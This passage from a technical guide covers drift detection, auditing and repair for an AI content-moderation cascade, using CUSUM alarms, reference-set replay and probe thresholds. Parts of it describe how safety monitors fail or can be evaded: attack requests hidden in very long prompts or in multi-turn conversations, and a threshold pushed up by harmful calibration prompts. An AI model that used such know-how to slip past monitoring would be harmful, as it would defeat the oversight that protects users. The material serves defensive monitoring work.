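Moderators can usually avoid this trade-off. A reviewer can judge a blocked message by reading it, without releasing it, so uniform sampling takes only the reviewer's time. On the platform, the large model upholds 5,000 escalations a day. Running it again would mostly produce the same verdicts, so people should audit these decisions, ideally without seeing the original verdicts. When a cascade's fast classifier blocks some messages outright, as GuardChain's does, the large model can audit those blocks because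 it has not yet reviewed them.

Wrongful removals are also much easier to measure than misses if they make up a sizeable share of blocked messages. If reviewers read 200 of the 5,000 messages the platform blocks in a day and find that 10 broke no rule, they would estimate 250 wrongful removals a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 140 to 450. Auditing 200 uniformly sampled cleared messages a day would find an average of one miss every 50 days.

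## How audited disagreements become a drift alarm

The number of disagreements in the messaging platform's audit varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong, so the operator needs a rule for deciding which rises to investigate. Investigating every rise wastes reviewers' time, but waiting for near certainty lets violations through in the meantime. The usual rules come from industrial quality control and research on data streams, so the platform's figures below are calculations, not results from a moderation service.

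### Why confirmed misses make the better alarm

Suppose the platform's miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The operator can track all disagreements, or only the misses that reviewers confirm among them. If misses occur independently, the standard deviation of a weekly count is roughly the square root of its average.

| | All disagreements | Confirmed misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 153 | 12.6 |
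| Week with a doubled miss rate | 165 | 25.2 |
| Standard deviation in a normal week | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance of an alarm in the first full week | 9% | 76% |

The last row assumes one alarm set at 183 disagreements and another at 22 confirmed misses. Each threshold is reached by chance in about one normal week in 100. Both counts rise by 12.6, but the disagreement count also includes about 140 of the large model's false positives, and their random variation hides the rise.

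The operator could get an equally clear signal from raw disagreements by auditing about 12 times as many messages, or 240,000 a day, which is nearly half the large model's current workload. Adjudicating the existing 153 disagreements takes reviewers about three and a half hours a week. If they spent that time on 153 cleared messages chosen at random, they would find a miss about once in 65 weeks. Reviewers should therefore adjudicate every disagreement before the operator pays for a larger sample.

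Any time left over is best spent giving upheld disagreements a second reading. If reviewers wrongly upheld 5% of the false alarms, the extra variation would shrink the rise from 3.5 to 2.8 standard deviations, even if the baseline included these errors.

The raw count is still useful for monitoring the large model. If an update raised the model's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.15%, daily disagreements would rise from 22 to 32, or about two standard deviations of the daily count, while confirmed misses would stay level.

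### Choosing a baseline and a window

An alarm compares current counts with a baseline from a period when the system was working acceptably. Four weeks of audits would give the platform about 50 confirmed misses, so the estimated baseline would typically be off by 14%. With twelve weeks, the typical error would fall to 8%.

The operator can keep this baseline fixed or update it continually. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that quality engineers usually set a fixed baseline from a target or preliminary data, while researchers on data streams mostly use the average of all observations so far. An updated baseline can hide gradual change because it moves with it. If the miss rate grew by 2% a week, it would almost triple in a year, but each week's rate would be only about 5% above the average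 of the previous four weeks.

A fixed baseline is therefore safer, but it needs replacing whenever the operator retrains the fast classifier, updates the large model or edits the policy. Any of these can change the normal number of disagreements.

The window is the period over which the operator adds up the counts. On the platform, a doubled miss rate raises the count by 1.3 standard deviations over one day, 3.5 over one week and 7.1 over four weeks. But a four-week window reacts slowly. One week after a change, it still contains three normal weeks, so the count has risen by only 1.8 standard deviations. Using whole weeks also prevents ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends from causing alarms.

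These figures assume that misses are independent, but they often aren't. One scammer may send thousands of copies of a message, and several can land in the same day's sample. If the weekly variance were twice the average, a doubled miss rate would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The operator should measure the variation over past quiet weeks instead of relying on the square root. It can also count copies of the same message once.

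### The CUSUM and Page–Hinkley rules

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose a fixed window. E. S. Page introduced it for industrial inspection in 1954. Each day, the operator updates a running score:

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *μ* − *K*)

Here *X*ₜ is the number of confirmed misses on day *t*, *μ* is the baseline, and *K* is an allowance that stops small rises from accumulating. The score starts at zero and triggers the alarm when it exceeds a threshold *H*.

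The Page–Hinkley test, which is popular in research on data streams, keeps a plain running sum and compares it with its lowest point so far:

*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *μ* − *K*

alarm when *m*ₜ − (lowest *m* so far) > *H*

Franck and colleagues point out that the two rules are mathematically equivalent. The distance from the lowest point is the CUSUM score. Software for data streams often calls the allowance *δ* and the threshold *λ*, as *NOMAD* (2025) does.

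The standard choice for *K* is half the rise the operator most wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a CUSUM with this *K* detects a rise of that size faster than any other CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms. The platform's baseline is 1.8 confirmed misses a day, and a doubling would add 1.8, so *K* is 0.9. Each day's contribution is the number of confirmed misses minus 2.7. In the following invented series, the miss rate doubles on day 8 and *H* is 6.

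| Day | Confirmed misses | Running sum | Lowest so far | Difference (CUSUM score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.1 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4.8 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −7.2 | −7.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | −5.9 | −7.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3 | −5.6 | −7.2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5 | −3.3 | −7.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2 | −4.0 | −7.2 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 4 | −2.7 | −7.2 | 4.5 |
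| 12 | 3 | −2.4 | −7.2 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 5 | −0.1 | −7.2 | 7.1 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off because high counts keep occurring. No single day is alarming, since even at the normal rate, a day with five or more misses happens about once a month. The score was last at zero on day 6, which suggests that the change began around day 7 and tells the operator where to start looking for the cause.

#### Setting the threshold

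A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. With *H* at 6, the platform would have a false alarm about every 600 days on average and would detect a doubling after about 7 days. The weekly rule of 22 confirmed misses has a similar false-alarm rate but takes nine or ten days. Raising *H* to 7 would more than double the time between false alarms, to about 1,300 days, and add roughly one day of delay.

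The alarm detects larger changes sooner. If the miss rate rose tenfold, the audit would find about 18 misses a day, enough to set off the alarm on the first day. A CUSUM that tracked raw disagreements instead of confirmed misses, tuned to the same doubling and false-alarm rate, would take more than five weeks to detect the doubling.

An inaccurate baseline can undo this tuning. Suppose the true rate is 2.05 confirmed misses a day, but four weeks of data give an estimate of 1.8, which is an ordinary sampling error. False alarms would then come roughly every six months instead of every 20 months.

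Default settings can be completely wrong for rare violations. The CapyMOA library sets the Page–Hinkley allowance to 0.005 and the threshold to 50. If the platform entered each audited message as a 1 for a confirmed miss and a 0 otherwise, that allowance would be 50 times the normal miss rate, so the miss rate would have to rise more than fiftyfold before the sum tended to grow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) uses defaults that adjust better because they depend on the data's standard deviation *σ*. Its allowance is *σ*/2 and its threshold is 4*σ*. But such a threshold suits roughly bell-shaped data, and the platform's small daily counts are skewed towards high values.

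As written, the rules detect only increases. *Metric Hub* (2026) recommends a second trigger for decreases. The platform could apply it to raw disagreements to notice when the large model stops flagging violations.

### Tests that stay valid under daily checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once. If the operator ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

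Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem in a simulation. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate behaved correctly when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they rechecked it as data arrived, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%. They replaced it with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Their alarm goes off when

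lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The tolerance lets the operator ignore changes too small to matter. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the operator checks and however the traffic changes. This guarantee requires correct labels, but they can arrive late, so the method suits audits that reviewers finish days later.

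The bounds in the experiments are too wide for rare violations. With 1,000 labelled examples, the margin on the original error rate was about 2.5 percentage points, or 250 times the platform's miss rate. A test designed for counts needs less data. For example, the operator could start a ratio at 1 and multiply it each day by

2^*X* × e^(−1.8)

where *X* is the number of confirmed misses. This factor measures how much better a doubled miss rate explains the day's count than the normal rate does. If the rate never exceeds normal, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

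If the miss rate doubled on the first day of monitoring, this test would typically detect it within about five days. But normal days count as evidence against a doubling, so after 100 of them the ratio would typically have shrunk to about 10⁻²⁴. If the miss rate doubled then, the ratio would take about 12 weeks to reach 20. An alarm based on the average error since monitoring began is slow for the same reason.

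The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of them detects a change. If each test has a false-alarm probability of *δ*, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/*δ* steps. A CUSUM works similarly, because it discards old evidence each time it returns to zero. Both will eventually raise a false alarm, but for a service that runs for years, one every 20 months is acceptable in exchange for detecting a change within about a week.

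### Alarms by language, policy area and product surface

Platform-wide totals can hide a serious problem in one part of the traffic. If the miss rate rose tenfold in a language that accounts for 1% of cleared messages, confirmed misses across the platform would rise from 12.6 a week to 13.7, too small an increase to trigger any reasonable alarm.

An alarm for that language alone is more likely to catch the rise, but uniform sampling gives it little data. With 200 audits a day, the operator normally confirms one miss in the language every eight weeks. Two in one week would justify an alarm, but even after the tenfold rise, only 36% of weeks would have two or more. If the operator reserved 2,000 audits a day for the language, as the sampling section suggested, an alarm set at five confirmed misses a week would have a similar false-alarm rate and a 99% chance of detecting the rise within a week.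 Separate alarms for small segments are therefore of little use unless the operator also audits those segments more heavily.

Each added alarm brings its own false alarms. If the platform had one alarm for each of 20 languages, 8 policy areas and 4 product surfaces (such as private messages and group chats), it would have 32 alarms. If each had a 1% weekly false-alarm rate and they were independent, at least one would go off in about 27% of normal weeks. Monitoring every combination of language, policy area and surface would require 640 alarms and produce about six false ones a week.

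The operator could divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of segments, but this makes each alarm much less sensitive. A common alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the segments by their *p*-values, the probability of counts at least as high if nothing has changed. With 640 segments and a limit of 10%, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.10/640, the second smallest with 2 × 0.10/640, and so on, then flags every segment up to the last one that passes. If five segments have clearly changed, the fifth needs a *p*-value below 0.00078, whereas dividing the rate equally would require every segment to be below 0.00016.

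Applying the procedure to continuous monitoring is harder. In some versions the alarm threshold rises over time, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that late changes can then take a long time to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) notes that identifying which segments changed can require more evidence than showing that something changed somewhere. A global alarm can combine moderate evidence from many segments. The platform could run one CUSUM on the total to trigger an urgent investigation, and use a weekly ranked list of segments to decide where to audit more.

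### STUDD, an experiment with students and teachers

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, tested an alarm based directly on disagreement between a student model and its teacher. They trained the teacher, a classifier, on the first 500 or 1,000 items of a data stream and deployed it, then trained the student on the same items, using the teacher's predictions as labels. As new items arrived, a Page–Hinkley test tracked how often the two disagreed. When it raised an alarm, the system requested labels for a recent batch of items and retrained both models.

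Cerqueira and colleagues compared STUDD with nine other methods on 19 data streams, which covered subjects such as electricity prices, flying insects, rainfall and bicycle rentals. One of these nine methods never updated the model, one retrained it constantly, and four used true labels to detect changes. The researchers ranked all ten methods on each stream by accuracy and by the number of labels each method needed, with lower ranks being better.

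| Method | Average accuracy rank | Average label-cost rank |
|---|---|---|
| STUDD | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Never updated | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| Constantly retrained | 4.16 | 9.24 |
| Alarm from all true labels | 4.34 | 6.24 |
| Alarm from input features | 4.50 | 8.58 |

STUDD ranked ninth of ten for accuracy and second for using the fewest labels, behind only the model that was never updated. But on a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change, it matched the alarm that used all true labels, scoring a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for the model that was never updated. Kappa measures agreement with the correct answers, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

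STUDD failed on the Bike stream, where the task was to predict high or low demand for rental bicycles. Its kappa was 0.02, no better than that of the model that was never updated, while the four methods with access to labels reached 0.28 to 0.35. It also used no more labels than that model, which implies that STUDD never raised an alarm. Its low label use is therefore partly due to changes it failed to detect.

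Bike illustrates a general weakness of the design. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so if the correct answers change while the inputs stay similar, both models can keep giving the same outdated answers. Methods that used true labels did better even when only half the labels were available. In that setting, STUDD had the worst average accuracy rank in the comparison, however late the labels arrived.

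STUDD deploys the teacher and uses the student only for monitoring. A moderation cascade does the reverse, deploying the student as its fast classifier and using the large model for auditing. The large model reads the current policy, so it can disagree with the fast classifier about the gaming forum's new boosting rule even though members' posts haven't changed. A STUDD-style student wouldn't help detect that rule change. STUDD's models were also not language models but random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The study shows that disagreement between student and teacher can reveal a change, but its rankings can't be used to predict how well an audited cascade would do.

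### Other ways to monitor without labels

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced a later method, Detectron. Much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, its new classifiers are trained to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on a small new sample. Agreeing on one more old item counts for more than disagreeing on the entire new sample. For a baseline, Detectron repeats the training with a fresh sample of old data in place of the new sample. If the new classifiers disagree with the deployed one much more on the new sample than in the baseline, the new data probably falls outside what the deployed model's training covered. Detectron could detect some shifts in image and tabular data from as few as ten new items.

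Detectron needs the training data and a round of training for every test. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which needs neither. Its classifier learns a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one. D3M draws many versions of the predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. It learns the normal variation in this rate from many samples of old data, and raises an alarm when the rate for a new sample is higher than, for example, 95% of the earlier rates. In tests that included hospital records, D3M detected harmful shifts about as well as established methods and raised few alarms on harmless ones.

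An operator can borrow that calibration step. It would draw many artificial weeks from a quiet period's audits to learn, without assuming a formula, how much its counts normally vary. The rest of the method fits less well. Ginsberg and colleagues explain that without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in the inputs, not changes in which answer is correct. Rare violations also make the method harder to apply, because so few of them appear in any one sample.

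*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict where the first is wrong. The alarm tracks the share of items that the second model marks as probable errors. To control false alarms, the method assumes that wrongly marked items don't become more common after deployment. In the experiments, such items almost always made up less than 25% of those marked.

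A raw count of the platform's disagreements can serve as the same kind of alarm, with the large model marking probable errors. But even a small rise in the large model's false positive rate would violate the assumption.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds an alarm on prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier that corrects a model's labels with a few human ones. One experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions. Each time step supplied one question with a correct label and 15 that another model had labelled. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Using both kinds of label raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the correct labels alone. With the most accurate labelling model,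 GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450.

The gain was modest even though errors were common. On the platform, violations would be so rare among randomly chosen messages that reviewers would still use their time better by adjudicating disagreements.

### Cheaper signals from scores and input features

The operator can track the fast classifier's scores, or features such as length and vocabulary, at almost no cost. These measures cover all 9.5 million cleared messages and respond immediately. But *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that statistical tests on individual features don't account for the model's performance, so they can raise alarms when accuracy hasn't fallen.

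A new game, for example, can change a forum's vocabulary without adding any violations. The visible size of a change also doesn't indicate how much it will harm a classifier. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, shifting the digits sideways arguably looked the least disruptive to a person, but it was the only alteration they tested that consistently hurt the classifier's performance.

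In the STUDD experiments, the feature alarm was the most accurate method for detecting change without labels because it caused almost constant retraining. On 13 of the 19 streams, its alarms triggered label requests for more than 90% of the data. It also detected the change in the Bike stream that STUDD missed, but this required labels for 98% of that stream.

These signals can also stay the same while misses rise. The 720 scams that the platform's fast classifier confidently passes each day make up less than 0.01% of cleared messages, too few to noticeably alter the distribution of scores. A policy change such as the forum's ban on boosting doesn't change the features or the scores.

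Scores and features are more useful for deciding where to audit. If messages in one language suddenly become longer or receive unusual scores, the operator can move a few thousand audits there the same day and use the confirmed misses to judge whether the change is harmful. The rest of the audit should continue as before, because some harmful changes affect neither scores nor features.

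## Finding the cause of an alarm and repairing it

An alarm on confirmed misses shows that more violations are getting through, but not why. Tests for changes in data have the same limitation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that they make it hard to distinguish a parsing error inside a system from a seasonal change outside it. The operator needs to know the cause before choosing a repair. For example, retraining a classifier on wrongly parsed messages would only fit it to the parsing error.

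A reference set, which is a frozen collection of past items stored with both models' verdicts, can narrow down the cause. Because the items never change, a verdict that differs from the stored one means that something in the system has changed. The procedure below draws mainly on software testing and on research into language models as judges, not on reports from moderation services.

### What to keep in the reference set

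*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set of important cases and past failures, which the operator reruns whenever the model version or the prompt changes. For the messaging platform, suppose this set has 5,000 messages, all of which reviewers have adjudicated:

- 2,000 ordinary cleared messages
- 2,000 harmless messages that resemble violations, including past false alarms
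- 1,000 violations, including past misses

Difficult messages make up most of the set because verdicts on them change first. If an update raised the large model's false positive rate on ordinary messages from 0.10% to 0.15%, the set's 2,000 ordinary messages would produce only about one extra false positive. Replaying the set can therefore reveal a change, but it can't estimate how common errors are in live traffic.

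For each message, the operator stores the raw text, the features the fast classifier computed from it, the score, the threshold, the large model's verdict, the policy text and the versions of both models.

### Replaying both models

The operator can check the fast classifier first, because it takes little compute to run and should give nearly the same scores every time on the same messages. If its scores have changed and nobody has deployed a new version, the likely cause is the software or the input features. If running the classifier on the stored features reproduces the old scores, the fault is in the step that turns messages into features. If the scores match but the verdicts differ, the threshold has changed.

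Tiny differences in scores are normal. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran the same language model on two types of graphics processor. The activations were identical at only one of the 17 layers they compared, but the share of harmless prompts that a probe flagged changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.

Next, the operator runs the current large model on the whole set twice, once with the policy text that goes with the stored verdicts and once with today's text. Two comparisons then separate a model update from a policy edit:

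- The stored verdicts and the current model's verdicts share the old policy, so differences between them come from the model.
- The current model's two sets of verdicts differ only in the policy text, so differences between them come from the edit.

Some verdicts will change by chance. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four language models compare chatbot answers repeatedly, with the model version fixed and deliberate randomness turned off. Depending on the model, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed on identical reruns. On the platform's reference set, that would be between 7 and 485 messages. A moderation model may be steadier, because spotting a violation is often easier than judging which of two answers is better, but the operator has to measure this. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

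*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may change the software, hardware or model behind a fixed version name. Its method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens over time, and can detect a single step of extra training. An operator without inside access may be unable to tell what changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that version updates clearly changed how hosted models scored essays, but it could not separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software. Whether the weights or the software changed, the operator has to remeasure the large model's sensitivity and false positive rate.

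*Case as Judge* (2026) reports that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter a language model's decisions on unchanged content. Running the model on the same content under the old and new policy texts before publishing an edit would reveal any unintended changes in its decisions.

#### Looking beyond the totals

The operator should count changed verdicts message by message. If an update makes the large model flag 60 messages it used to pass and pass 60 it used to flag, the total number of flagged messages stays the same even though 120 verdicts have changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that a version with a better overall score can still fail on items the old version got right.

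*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. One update made a model more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another made a model give 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each way scores can change when the large model is updated. If all scores move together, the operator can recalibrate them. If items change places in the ranking, no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so the new version has to score everything again. If the scores bunch together, the operator shouldn't use the new version. They propose making about 200 test calls to tell these cases apart. An operator who reads only the model's explanations could miss the bunching,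 because the explanations still look normal.

#### When no verdict changes

If neither model's verdicts have changed by more than chance would explain, the traffic has probably changed. The cause could also be a fault that affects only new kinds of messages, such as a parser that fails on a format introduced last week. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a changed population and a data fault can affect the same features. The operator can check for such a fault by recomputing the fast classifier's scores for recent messages from their raw text and comparing them with the scores in the live log. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) notes that some outside changes, such as a service outage, end on their own and don't justify retraining.

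The operator then sorts the confirmed misses by topic, language and account. Ten misses in a week from a language that normally produces one every eight weeks would be clear evidence that the problem is in that language. If the misses come from a few accounts or are written in the same odd way, evasion is more likely.

The overall miss rate can also rise because a group's share of traffic changes. Suppose 5 in 10,000 cleared messages about one game are misses, and the game grows from 5% to 15% of the platform's cleared messages. The overall miss rate then rises by 42%, even though the fast classifier is as accurate on every topic as before. In that case, a lower threshold for that topic might be enough. A rising miss rate within the topic would instead suggest that the classifier needs new training data.

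### A worked example

Suppose the platform adopts the gaming forum's ban on boosting on the day it updates its large model. In the following week, reviewers confirm 30 misses instead of the usual 12.6, which triggers the alarm. Disagreements rise from 153 to 240, so false alarms rise from about 140 to 210. The operator replays the reference set, which includes 60 offers of boosting that the old policy allowed.

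| Comparison on the same 5,000 messages | Changed verdicts | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, stored and current | 0 | None |
| Current large model, two identical runs | 25 | Scattered borderline messages |
| Large model under the old policy, stored and current | 120 | 90 harmless messages newly flagged |
| Current large model, old and new policy | 85 | 60 boosting offers newly flagged |

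The fast classifier and its features are unchanged. In the third row, the updated large model flags more harmless messages, which explains the additional false alarms. In the fourth row, the new rule works as intended, and its other 25 changes match the variation between identical runs.

The operator then reads the 30 confirmed misses and finds that 17 are offers of boosting. The other 13 are close to the normal weekly number, so nothing suggests that the rest of the traffic has become worse. The policy edit alone therefore caused the alarm, while the model update separately increased the reviewers' work.

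Corrected for the sampling rate and the large model's sensitivity, the 17 confirmed offers imply about 1,300 a day. As a temporary repair, the operator escalates every message that mentions ranks, accounts and payment together to the large model. If 40,000 messages a day match, the model's workload rises by 8%. Reviewers check its verdicts, which then serve as labels for retraining the fast classifier under the new rule. The ordinary audit continues, because some offers won't use the expected words.

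The same reasoning applies to other causes.

| Cause | Signature | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software or feature fault | Fast classifier's scores change without a planned update | Fix the fault or restore the old version |
| Update to the model a probe reads | The probe's scores change on stored items | Reset the threshold, and retrain if the ranking has worsened |
| Large-model update | Verdicts change under the old policy | Remeasure its errors and set a new baseline, or keep the old version |
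| Policy edit | Verdicts change only with the new policy text | Escalate the topic, then relabel and retrain |
| Distribution shift | Replay is stable, and misses cluster in a topic, language or format | Retrain on adjudicated examples |
| Evasion | Replay is stable, and misses share accounts or a disguise | Search for related attacks, then retrain |
| Unclear rule | Reviewers say that the policy permits either verdict | Rewrite the rule |

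### How a frozen classifier decays

A frozen classifier keeps the same weights. If it reads only text, it gives the same message the same score for as long as the software works, so it decays only when the traffic or the policy changes. A linear probe has an additional weakness, because it computes

score = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

where *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the underlying model produces for text *x*, and *w* and *b* are the probe's fixed weights and offset. Updating the underlying model changes *h*, so the same text can receive a different score.

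#### A simulated update

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used two Qwen language models to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that represents the text. They trained a simple classifier on these embeddings and froze it. They then added noise to the test embeddings or rotated them to imitate model updates.

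The results were measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifiers' AUC started at 0.85 to 0.90. At a noise level of 0.028, it fell to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of the errors. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

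The errors stayed confident because the classifier turns any score far from the boundary into a probability near 0 or 1, even when the score is on the wrong side. Noise pushes scores across the boundary in both directions without systematically moving them closer to it.

The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, but it didn't involve a real model update. The simulated changes were also larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say that a noise level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. By their own formula, noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions adds a vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They list the size of changes in production updates as an open question.

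#### Real updates

Real updates can move a model's activations about as far as random noise does, with much less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to later models built from them. Distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, but on prompts like those used in training, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 across all the successors. One likely reason is that a real update moves the activations for many texts in similar ways, so harmful and harmless prompts stay separated, whereas random noise moves the activations for each text differently.

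Other probes did worse in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which froze four kinds of probe while updating two open models. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Across all updates, 57% of tests on probes for private information showed such a drop, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. In a follow-up test, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models therefore still contained the information, but the old probe weights no longer extracted it correctly.

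A stable AUC doesn't show that a cascade still works as intended, because AUC ignores the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more harmless messages cross the threshold. Shire and Kim found this in public model releases. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

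In the comparison where the false positive rate fell, the probe's detection of harmful prompts also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. In a cascade, extra false positives would show up quickly as more work for the large model. A drop in detection would let more harmful prompts through and reduce the cost of running the large model, so the operator might notice it only through an audit or a replay.

#### Inputs that differ from the training data

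A classifier can also fail when nothing in the system has changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and ran tests that imitated differences between training data and production traffic. For one test, they hid attack requests among software code in extremely long prompts. Similar prompts built around harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

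| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful sentences barely affect the result when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround them. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this didn't help enough. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but multiplied the training cost by 22. The rolling-window probe takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

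Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed one weakness but left others in place. The probe still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, down from 36% before the training. A classifier handling production traffic can therefore need several separate repairs.

A reference set of short prompts would not have revealed that the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, because every stored verdict would have stayed the same on replay. The operator should therefore add recent audited items to the set when new formats appear, and store both models' verdicts on them.

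### Resetting the threshold

If the fast classifier still ranks items well, the easiest repair is to set a new threshold. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts after each update and chose a threshold that flagged the top 1%. In the nine comparisons where they tested this repair, it returned the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always recover, though. In the case with the worst false positive rate, the original probe had caught 39.6% of harmful prompts, and the probe with the new threshold caught 35.1%.

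The stored prompts used to set the threshold must be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, those prompts took the top ten places and pushed the threshold above every harmless one. The probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. An operator should therefore have people confirm that each of these prompts is harmless, and restrict who can add more. The operator also needs stored violations to measure how many the new threshold catches.

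Lowering the threshold can't recover most confident passes without an unreasonable increase in the large model's workload. In the sampling example, escalating the 500,000 cleared messages that score about 0.10 would double that workload and catch about 450 misses a day, but the 450 misses among the confident passes would still get through.

### Retraining on adjudicated misses

Retraining can help with confident passes if the new data includes examples of them. Disagreements are an obvious source, but the operator has to adjudicate them first, because more than nine in ten of the platform's disagreements are false alarms that would otherwise be labelled as violations.

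Training only on disagreements differs from ordinary distillation, which uses the large model's labels on a broad mix of messages. Keeping only disagreements removes nearly all the messages the large model judged correctly but keeps all of its false alarms.

Training on those false alarms would also turn measurement errors into wrongful removals. If the large model read all the cleared traffic, it would wrongly flag about 9,500 harmless messages a day, which recipients currently still get. If retraining made the fast classifier escalate half of these messages and the large model repeated its mistakes, the platform would remove about 4,750 more harmless messages a day, nearly as many as the 5,000 messages it removes now.

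The disagreement rate would fall at the same time because the fast classifier would have learned the large model's errors, so the repair would look successful on a dashboard.

A fast classifier can learn mistakes even from a strong large model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A fast classifier trained on those verdicts without review could start blocking students and security staff.

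Adjudicated false alarms are still useful for training the fast classifier, as examples of what not to flag. Real misses are scarce, at about 50 every four weeks. To find more, the operator can search past traffic for similar messages and have reviewers check the results before training on them.

#### DriftGuard

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested a system that both detects changes in toxic comments and retrains a classifier on selected examples. It compares recent comments with a reference batch through five monitors:

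- the overall distribution of character sequences
- the frequency and severity of attacks on people's identity
- the classifier's uncertainty
- the level of toxicity the classifier predicts
- the share of comments that are toxic but that the classifier passes

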